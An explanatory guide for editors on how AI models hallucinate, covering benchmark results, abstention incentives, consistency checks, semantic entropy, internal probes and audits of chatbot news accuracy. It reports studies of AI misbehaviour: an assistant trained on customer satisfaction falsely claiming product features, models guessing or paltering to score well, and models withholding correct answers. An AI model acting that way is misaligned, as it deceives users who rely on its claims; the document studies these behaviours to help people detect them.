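They first compared two of OpenAI's smaller models. With no rule stated, o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, but it got far more wrong because it almost never declined to answer. They then told both models to make their best guess every time.

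| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the original comparison, o4-mini would rank first on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, even though it made more than three times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. Once both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, so its lower original score came from guessing less often rather than from having less knowledge.

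The table also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. When it guessed instead, it gave 5.8 more correct answers per hundred questions and 55.9 more wrong ones, so about nine in ten of the added answers were wrong.

For the main experiment, the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and added a consistency check. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The researchers kept the first answer if they did and replaced it with "I don't know" if they didn't. The wrong-answer figures below are each model's accuracy minus its published net score (correct minus wrong), so rounding may put them off by about a point.

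| No rule stated | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two-thirds of the errors, but it also removed some correct answers from every model. A developer judged only on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the check out.

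Next, the researchers stated the rule in each question. They offered partial credit for "I don't know" instead of a penalty for errors, which creates the same incentive. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, declining earned 75% of the credit for a correct answer. At a threshold of zero, they told the models to make their best guess, and used the second answer to help choose a better answer rather than to decide whether to decline. With the rule stated, the check improved the average score of all four models at every threshold, including zero, so a developer would no longer have to give up accuracy to adopt it.

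The instruction also helped without the check. When each error took one point off the score, stating that rule raised the net score per hundred questions from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, from 7 to 14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 43 to 46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The check alone did about as well as the instruction alone for Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and better for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

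Stricter instructions made the models decline more often, with one exception, but not often enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. These scores mean that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong when it was told to answer only if 75% sure, and more than a tenth were wrong when it was told to answer only if 90% sure.

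The researchers used the four models' default settings and did not try to match their costs, so the experiment doesn't rank them fairly. SimpleQA's questions are also more obscure than most questions about news, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

### How much models decline is partly a design choice

Models that know similar amounts can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both knowledge and how often models decline. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining neither raises nor lowers the score. This is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

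The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is not the percentage of answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. It measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. If $a$ is accuracy and $h$ is the hallucination rate, then

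$$\text{share of all questions answered wrongly} = h\,(1-a)$$

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate excludes the questions a model answered correctly and is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, rather than, for example, declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 failed to answer 32.8% of the questions correctly, so it answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly (72.6% of 32.8%). Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered 22.0% of all questions wrongly.

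Claude Fable 5.1 tried to answer more questions than Claude Fable 5. For every hundred questions, it gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the newer model would score −4 and the older one −1. The newer model could therefore be worse for a newsroom, even though the benchmark shows no difference.

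Even specialists can misread the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the company's tests, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly.

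The rate can also make a better model look worse. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 has a hallucination rate of 50%. One that gets 90 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 has a rate of 80%, although it makes about a third as many errors.

Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version at its highest effort setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the share of questions it answers wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because it gives a wrong answer to 12 of every 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, it would score 43. If each lost nine, it would score −29, below the zero it would get for declining every question.

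Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Whatever their accuracy, they can give wrong answers to at most 4% of all the test's questions. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%.

Google's models used to guess far more. Gemini 3 Pro's guessing rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the next version's rate fell by 38 percentage points, to about 50%. The later fall to 4% is hard to compare exactly because the questions changed, but the new questions alone probably don't explain such a large drop.

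A model could lower its hallucination rate by declining questions that it would have answered correctly, but OpenAI's models improved without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore fell by more than 44%.

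These comparisons don't isolate the cause, because developers change many things between versions. Still, both companies' new versions were more accurate, yet Anthropic's guessed more and OpenAI's guessed less. So how much a model knows doesn't alone determine how often it guesses when it lacks the answer.

This progress also complicates the claim that leaderboards slow progress on honesty, since GPT-6 Astra improved while most tests still graded answers as right or wrong. But the incentives have started to change too. Artificial Analysis now counts AA-Omniscience towards its main Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Anthropic has also begun to publish a net score that subtracts errors.

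### What declining costs

A model that declines more often gives fewer wrong answers but leaves more people without an answer. When GPT-5-mini was free to decline, it left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. Models also withhold some correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right by default and 46% when the researchers told it to guess, so it had been withholding nine correct answers per hundred questions.

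Whether that is a good trade depends on who is asking. A reporter who gets "I don't know" about a vote can phone the clerk and find out in a few minutes. A reader who asks on election day whether the polling station is still open may have no time to look elsewhere, or may turn to a less reliable source. But a wrong closing time could make that reader miss the vote, so a model that does not know should at least direct the reader to the election office.

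The consistency check gives a rough idea of how many correct answers are lost in avoiding wrong ones. GPT-5 lost 7 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided about 30 wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst trade-off, losing 10 to avoid about 19. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good, and most published errors do much more harm than that.

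A company selling a chatbot may have a reason to let it guess. Users see every refusal, but they notice a wrong answer only if they already know the right one or learn it later. A cautious chatbot can therefore seem less capable than a rival that guesses, and chatbots have largely stopped refusing questions about news.

Commercial pressure can also favour caution, because companies now advertise low hallucination rates. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra. On launch day, the reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its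 figures and OpenAI's come from different tests and are not comparable, so a hallucination rate means little unless its publisher states which questions it covers and what the denominator is.

### What an editor can set

An editor can tell the model in the prompt how heavily to count an error. For a background paragraph on the Eastmere budget, the prompt might tell the model to give a figure only if it is at least 90% sure, to treat a wrong figure as nine times as bad as a right one is good, and to write "not known" otherwise. It should also let the model leave out a doubtful detail and keep the rest. If the model is unsure of the vote count, for example, it can still write "The council rejected the budget in March", which is more useful than a refusal and safer than inventing a count.

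Asking a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday despite that instruction. A numerical confidence threshold makes the request clearer, but the SimpleQA results suggest setting it higher than the reliability the editor needs and still checking the answers.

Asking the same question in two separate chats is another quick precaution. It would have exposed the guesses about Kalai's birthday, because each attempt gave a different date. It won't expose an error the model has learned from repetition. If the training text repeated the misprinted Eastmere deficit, both chats will probably give $40 million.

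Before relying on a confidence threshold, a newsroom can test it on a hundred questions from its own archive whose answers it has already confirmed. The editor counts correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, then repeats the test at a second threshold. If more than a tenth of the answers the model gives at a 90% threshold are wrong, it is overconfident on that kind of question. If it refuses just as often at both thresholds, it is not following the instruction.

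For copy that readers will see, withholding a model's low-confidence answers is better than publishing every answer with a confidence label. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time, report 0% confidence every time, and still be perfectly calibrated. They suggest withholding such answers from people who disregard warnings.

Only the developer can retrain a model that estimates its own reliability poorly, or change what post-training rewards, how readily the model declines by default, and the internal circuits that lead it to decline. Web search gives the model more information, but according to OpenAI's preprint, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. Editors can still choose between models, and should compare the share of all questions each one answers wrongly as well as the share it answers correctly.

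## Testing whether a model can tell its true statements from its false ones

Telling a model to hold back doubtful answers works only if it can tell them from sound ones. Researchers have found signals that help distinguish a model's true statements from its false ones, but these signals are weakest for errors that the model repeats every time. Their experiments contradict the strongest form of some philosophers' argument that a model can't make this distinction because truth plays no part in how it writes.

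### The charge of indifference

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, unlike a lie, whose teller keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT. They argued that if the program has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, its design suggests that it aims to be convincing rather than accurate. Either way, they concluded, it is indifferent to truth even when it is right, since good bullshit often contains some truth.

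In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) questions whether something without a mind can be indifferent. It may not even be a speaker, just as stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" aren't greeting anyone. She proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind: a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that models can do this, but that suitable safeguards can prevent it.

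Fisher's example is a question about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a detailed story in which photographers captured the scene and Major emerged smiling. In November the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was on record. Fisher thought that ChatGPT might have begun checking its answers, though she couldn't see what had changed. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, rejects the charge of indifference, arguing that even on its own terms it has implausible implications.

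No evidence about accuracy could count against the charge that a language model has no attitude to truth, which is a problem for an editor. A talking thermometer has no attitude to truth either, yet what it announces depends on the temperature. Nozick's conditions, applied to a source, require only that what the source says depends on the facts in this way, and experiments can measure that dependence.

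### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked models multiple-choice questions about whether a statement was true and recorded the probability they gave to "true". They also recorded whether the models asserted the statement to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between that probability and the assertion. An index near 1 means that what a model asserts has little to do with what it treats as probable. An index near 0 means that the two are closely linked, although a systematic liar would also score near 0.

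One of their experiments took place in a simulated shop. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the customer couldn't. For the cheapest product, the table confirmed the feature the customer wanted, ruled it out or left it blank. The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the table showed | Assistant claimed the feature, before | After |
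|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before this training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when the product lacked it. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, so a customer could learn very little from the claim. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues attribute the change mostly to the assistant no longer reporting what it had seen, rather than to confusion about it.

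Models can therefore be more or less indifferent to the truth, and training can make them more so. The models tested were small, and commercial developers reward accuracy as well as satisfaction, so the figures don't apply to current chatbots. But a news product tuned mainly on readers' ratings would run the same risk.

### What a model's confidence is worth

Reinforcement learning made GPT-4's well-calibrated probabilities less accurate, but an assistant can still carry useful information about its own errors, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found with Qwen3-14B. They showed the model its own answers to short factual questions and asked whether each was true. If $z$ is the model's score for the token "True" minus its score for "False", the implied probability that the answer is right is

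$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

They judged these probabilities by two measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.78 on questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the model's 0.314 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored if it gave 50% every time.

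So the model ranked its answers fairly well but gave them misleading percentages. The researchers replaced $z$ with $\alpha z + \beta$ and chose the two constants using 500 questions with known answers. This lowered the Brier score to 0.189 without changing the ranking.

They also trained an add-on, called a selector, to predict whether an answer was right. The table shows the results when each method released only the answers it rated above a confidence threshold. The figures combine thresholds of 65% and 85%. The researchers did not use NQ-Open, a second question set, for training or for adjusting the scores.

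| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: share of answers wrong | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own score | 71.0% | 35.7% | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Adjusted score | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

The selector answered more trivia questions than the adjusted score did, with fewer errors. All three methods failed on the unfamiliar set. Even at the 85% threshold, about a third of the answers the selector released were wrong, and declining every question would have scored better. The automatic grading was too strict, and a human review of 150 responses found 40 right answers marked wrong. Correcting those grades still didn't show that the selector was better than declining every question on NQ-Open. A selector tuned on general trivia could fail in the same way on local politics, and an editor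 couldn't tell from its output.

Terven and colleagues also tried training the model to decline to answer. The best version got 22.1% of its trivia answers wrong, compared with 42.9% for the original model with the threshold stated in the prompt. The trained version also answered far fewer questions, and the results varied too much between training runs to show which training method worked best.

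### Signals inside the network

Developers can also examine the numbers that pass through a model's layers. A probe is a small classifier that learns from those numbers, using answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions. It separated right answers from errors that varied between attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. An untrained reader who sees only the finished text has no comparable evidence.

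Anthropic's researchers traced one such signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. By default, the model declined questions about people, but internal features that respond to familiar names switched that default off. When the researchers interfered with these features, the model made up facts about a person it had no information on. The same thing can happen without interference when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. For example, the model could make up how a councillor voted in 2019 if her name appears in hundreds of articles but none of them reports that vote.

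Why would a model answer when its own internal activity indicates that it shouldn't? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with ones that had no definitive answer, ones about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and ones for which they had removed a necessary document. Before the model wrote anything, they computed a margin:

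$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the model's highest score for a token that could begin an answer, and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is its highest score for a token that could begin a reply such as "Don't know". A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

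The margin is close to a sum of contributions from the network's components, so the researchers could look for the components responsible for it. They put an adjustable switch on each component and trained the switches to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed every switch towards "on" and, in a separate run, towards "off", and kept the components whose switches did not move as pushed. In the median model, these made up 5.2% of all components. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured declining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision.

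In one experiment, strengthening the late components cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small network that took each component's contribution as a separate input chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. Needless refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7%.

Most of that gain doesn't depend on having found this particular circuit. The strongest rival method, which uses a model's full internal activity, averaged about 79%. The small network's gain over the margin shrank to 6.9 points on two question sets it hadn't seen.

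The work also covers only unanswerable questions. It could help when a reporter gives a model a press release and asks for a vote count that the release omits. It doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the more common problem in fact-checking.

### Semantic entropy

An editor who uses a commercial chatbot can't attach a probe to it, but can ask it the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

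1. Ask the question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$:

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose an editor asks ten times when Eastmere's library opened. If all ten answers give 1962, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1, or 0. If four answers give 1962, three give 1964 and three give 1971, it is

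$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.3) = 1.09$$

The highest possible value for three groups is ln 3, or 1.10, so the model is choosing among the three dates almost at random. The most common answer is 1962, but it makes up only 40% of the answers and shouldn't be published.

Grouping answers by meaning is the important step. "It opened in 1962" and "The library has served the town since 1962" share few words, so a method that compared wording would wrongly count them as different answers. A review for clinicians, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than confidence measures based on individual tokens.

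Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as drawing one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use less, with probes that estimate the entropy. The consistency check in the SimpleQA experiment was a simple version of the sampling method. It used only two samples and removed between a third and about two-thirds of the errors. However, SimpleQA's questions are obscure, and guesses about obscure facts tend to vary.

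### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can't distinguish knowledge from a mistake that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations and describe as a subset of hallucinations. Later work has measured how many hallucinations fall outside that subset.

Tan and colleagues called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. In their comparison of nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, comparing repeated samples will detect a shrinking share of models' errors.

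The next table gives AUROC for several detection methods on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on a different question set | 0.91 | 0.73 |

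Semantic entropy does worse than chance on repeated errors because those errors, by definition, don't vary, while some right answers vary a little. The probes do better on these errors, but they also lose accuracy, especially on a question set they weren't trained on.

More recent models show the same weakness. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on seven question sets, mostly with ten samples per question. The AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. Across the paper's tests, the share of hallucinated answers whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% for ambiguous questions to 99% for financial summaries.

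The 99% may partly reflect how the texts were grouped. They were grouped by overall similarity, without checking whether each implied the other, so two summaries that differed only in a company's name or a figure could have ended up together. On GPT-5.4's summaries, a finer measure of similarity scored 0.75 and the standard method scored 0.49, so the samples did contain useful differences. An editor comparing several drafts of a long text should check the names, dates and figures one by one, because drafts that seem to agree overall can still differ in details that matter.

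Rephrasing a question can expose some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is rephrased from errors that recur under any phrasing. Confusingly, it calls the recurring kind "confabulation". If two phrasings get different answers, the model may well have the correct one stored, but the editor still has to find out which answer is correct.

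A second model can also help detect errors that a model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues also used one model's internal activity to judge another model's answers, which improved detection of repeated errors. A larger judging model from a different family worked best. Models trained on the same misprinted article may still share its error, so two models are not two independent sources.

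None of these methods can check a model's answer against an event it has no information about. If a model without web search is asked about last night's budget vote in Eastmere, it may answer "approved" ten times out of ten because the council usually approves its budgets. The entropy of its answers is then zero, and a probe might find nothing wrong, even if the council rejected the budget. The signals measure how well an answer fits what the model has learned, so a confident answer about anything after the training cut-off is at best a good forecast.

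### Self-checks for an editor

When an error would be serious, it is worth taking a few minutes to ask the question several times in separate chats, including a few attempts with different wording or another company's model. If the answers disagree, that is a good reason to drop the claim until a source settles it. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same error. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong and 12 of those vary between attempts, discarding the 12 leaves 8 errors among 88 answers, or about 9%, even if the check discards no correct answers.

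Asking for evidence helps when it gives the editor something outside the model to inspect. If the model has summarized a press release, the editor can ask it to quote the sentence containing the vote count, then search the release for that sentence. If it isn't there, the editor removes the figure. The editor also needs to look up any reference the model gives from memory, because the model may have made it up along with the claim.

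A model's explanation of its answer is not evidence of this kind, because it is more text from the same model, which can justify a false date as fluently as a true one. Telling a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably make it more truthful either. In Liang and colleagues' tests of models from 2024 and earlier, that instruction increased both empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

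Asking "Are you sure?" is the least useful check unless someone has tested it. When Terven and colleagues relied on Qwen3-14B's unadjusted judgement of its own trivia answers, more than a third of the answers that passed were wrong. They also cite earlier research in which models' stated confidence was often too high. A newsroom can check such ratings with the same archive test it uses for confidence thresholds. If the answers a model rates at 90% are right only 70% of the time, the editor should read its "90%" as 70%. The editor should repeat the test for each new subject and version of the model.

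## Reading the error rates reported for AI answers about news

A newsroom's own archive test covers only the questions the newsroom thought to ask. Published audits are much larger, but their headline figures are hard to reconcile. Between September 2025 and May 2026, three organisations reported failure rates of 35%, 45% and 90% for chatbots' answers about news. The figures differ mainly because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

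The 45% comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded about 3,000 answers, including some to extra questions that individual broadcasters added. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

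NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI systems against standards set by experts. In May 2026, its *Introducing NewsBench* reported on four chatbots' answers to more than 3,100 questions. It gave a 90% chance that an answer about the coming US midterm elections would be materially flawed.

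### What counted as a failure

The EBU's journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added value judgements that the source didn't contain. The 45% includes every answer with a significant issue on at least one of these criteria. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

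A significant sourcing issue could be either a claim that the cited page didn't support or the lack of any direct source. A correct answer without links could therefore count towards the 45%. The EBU's summary that AI "routinely misrepresents news content" is broader than what the combined figure measures.

The combined figure also does not show the differences between the four assistants. The last column below comes from the EBU's published counts for its general question about factual accuracy.

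| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini has by far the worst combined score but the best score for factual accuracy. The EBU's published accuracy figure also counts misquotations, which were common in Gemini's answers, and by that measure all four assistants have error rates between 18% and 22%. Gemini's 72% rate of sourcing problems matters more to an editor who plans to follow the links than to one who will check every fact independently.

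Combining several tests always produces a rate at least as high as the worst single one. If the faults occur independently at rates $f_1, f_2, \dots$, the share of answers with at least one fault is

$$F = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots$$

Forum AI combined three tests of AI answers. Across all subjects, about 30% of answers contained a factual error, almost a quarter leaned towards one party and about 15% cited a foreign outlet under state control. For elections, the factual error rate was nearly 36%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). If election answers had failed the other two tests at the usual rates, and independently, the share failing at least one test would be 1 − 0.64 × 0.75 × 0.85, or 59%. Even if no answer had failed more than one test, the share would be only 76%.

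For 90% of election answers to count as flawed, they must have failed on neutrality or sources much more often than other answers did, or the source test must have covered more than state-controlled outlets. Forum AI's announcement doesn't give separate election rates for those two tests. But according to the published figures, about 54% of election answers counted as flawed even though the grader found no factual error in them.

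Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by one of Forum AI's own experts, soon dropped that distinction. Its headline describes the tools as "wrong 90% of the time", but the share of answers with a factual error was 36%.

Auditors also set different thresholds for an error. The EBU counted an inaccuracy as significant only if it could materially mislead a reader, while Forum AI counted any false claim that someone could verify, including a share price off by a few dollars. Auditors also define bad sources differently. *NewsBench*, Forum AI's paper on the test (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), classes Al Jazeera as state-controlled but exempts the BBC as editorially independent. Someone who classed Al Jazeera differently would get a different failure rate from the same answers.

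### Who chose the questions

The EBU chose its 30 questions from real audience searches, without trying to make the assistants fail. It favoured questions that most of the broadcasters had covered. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of equally real questions could have changed the average a lot.

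Each question also began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few readers would type. The EBU included this to see how assistants handled its members' journalism. Graders didn't penalise answers for using other sources, but the request may still have caused some of the sourcing faults. For example, when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, and cited Wikipedia's article about Yle.

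NewsGuard tests chatbots on claims from its own database of false claims, according to its explanation reproduced in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The 35% is therefore the rate at which chatbots repeated a known falsehood when a prompt raised it. The share of ordinary news answers that are false could be much lower.

The error rate also depends on which falsehoods are tested. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the share of prompts on which chatbots either repeated the false claim or declined to answer fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. The chatbots probably did not improve that much in a month. June's claims concerned stories such as the war between Israel and Iran and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, and NewsGuard (2025) attributed that month's failures partly to a shortage of reliable reporting while false claims were spreading.

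For Forum AI's study, Wilde and colleagues took 1,500 of their 3,135 prompts from places such as Reddit, generated 885, and had experts write 750, some of them deliberately adversarial. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports factual errors in 26% of answers to questions of lasting interest and 44% of answers about breaking news. The overall rate of about 30% therefore depends on how many of the prompts were about breaking news.

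The form of a question can affect the error rate as much as its subject. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* reports that many chatbots scored above 90% on same-day news in a Stanford-led test, but the questions were multiple-choice.

### What the rate is a share of

NewsGuard's comparison looks different once refusals are included. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. NewsGuard classifies every response as a false claim, a refusal or a debunk, so the percentage of debunks is whatever remains after subtracting the published percentages for the other two.

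| Share of prompts | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim or declined | 49% | 35% |

Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, a substantial increase but much smaller than a doubling. The share of all prompts that got a correct answer also rose.

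NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the average "fail rate" had doubled. About two weeks earlier, the company had defined that term to include refusals, and by that definition the rate fell from 49% to 35%.

Whether the chatbots became more useful depends on how harmful a false answer is. For every hundred prompts, they gave 14 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a false one loses one, their score fell slightly, from 33 to 30. If a false answer loses three points, it fell from −3 to −40. The chatbots therefore became less useful for most newsroom purposes.

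The loss of refusals doesn't explain the whole rise. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so none of its later errors could have replaced refusals, yet a year later it repeated false claims almost half the time. If the average gives all ten chatbots equal weight, Perplexity alone accounts for nearly 5 points of the 17-point rise. Either it became worse at spotting falsehoods or the later claims were harder.

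Error rates for individual chatbots rest on very few prompts. AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) lists 56.67% for Inflection's Pi, 46.67% for Perplexity, 16.67% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. These percentages match 17, 14, 5 and 3 failures out of 30. If so, Gemini and Claude differ by only two answers, too few to show that either is better.

Forum AI's results depend on whether the rate is a share of answers or of individual claims.

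| | Answers with at least one false claim | Claims per answer | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Grok does worse than Claude per answer but better per claim, because its answers contain more claims. A developer could improve the per-answer score just by making answers shorter. An editor who uses one typical claim from a Claude answer without checking it has about a 4% risk of publishing an error, compared with about 41% for a whole answer.

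A fault can also look more common than it is when its rate is calculated from only some of the answers. The EBU found serious misquotation in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. That is 128 answers, or about 5% of all answers in the study. The 12% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust a quotation.

### Who graded the answers

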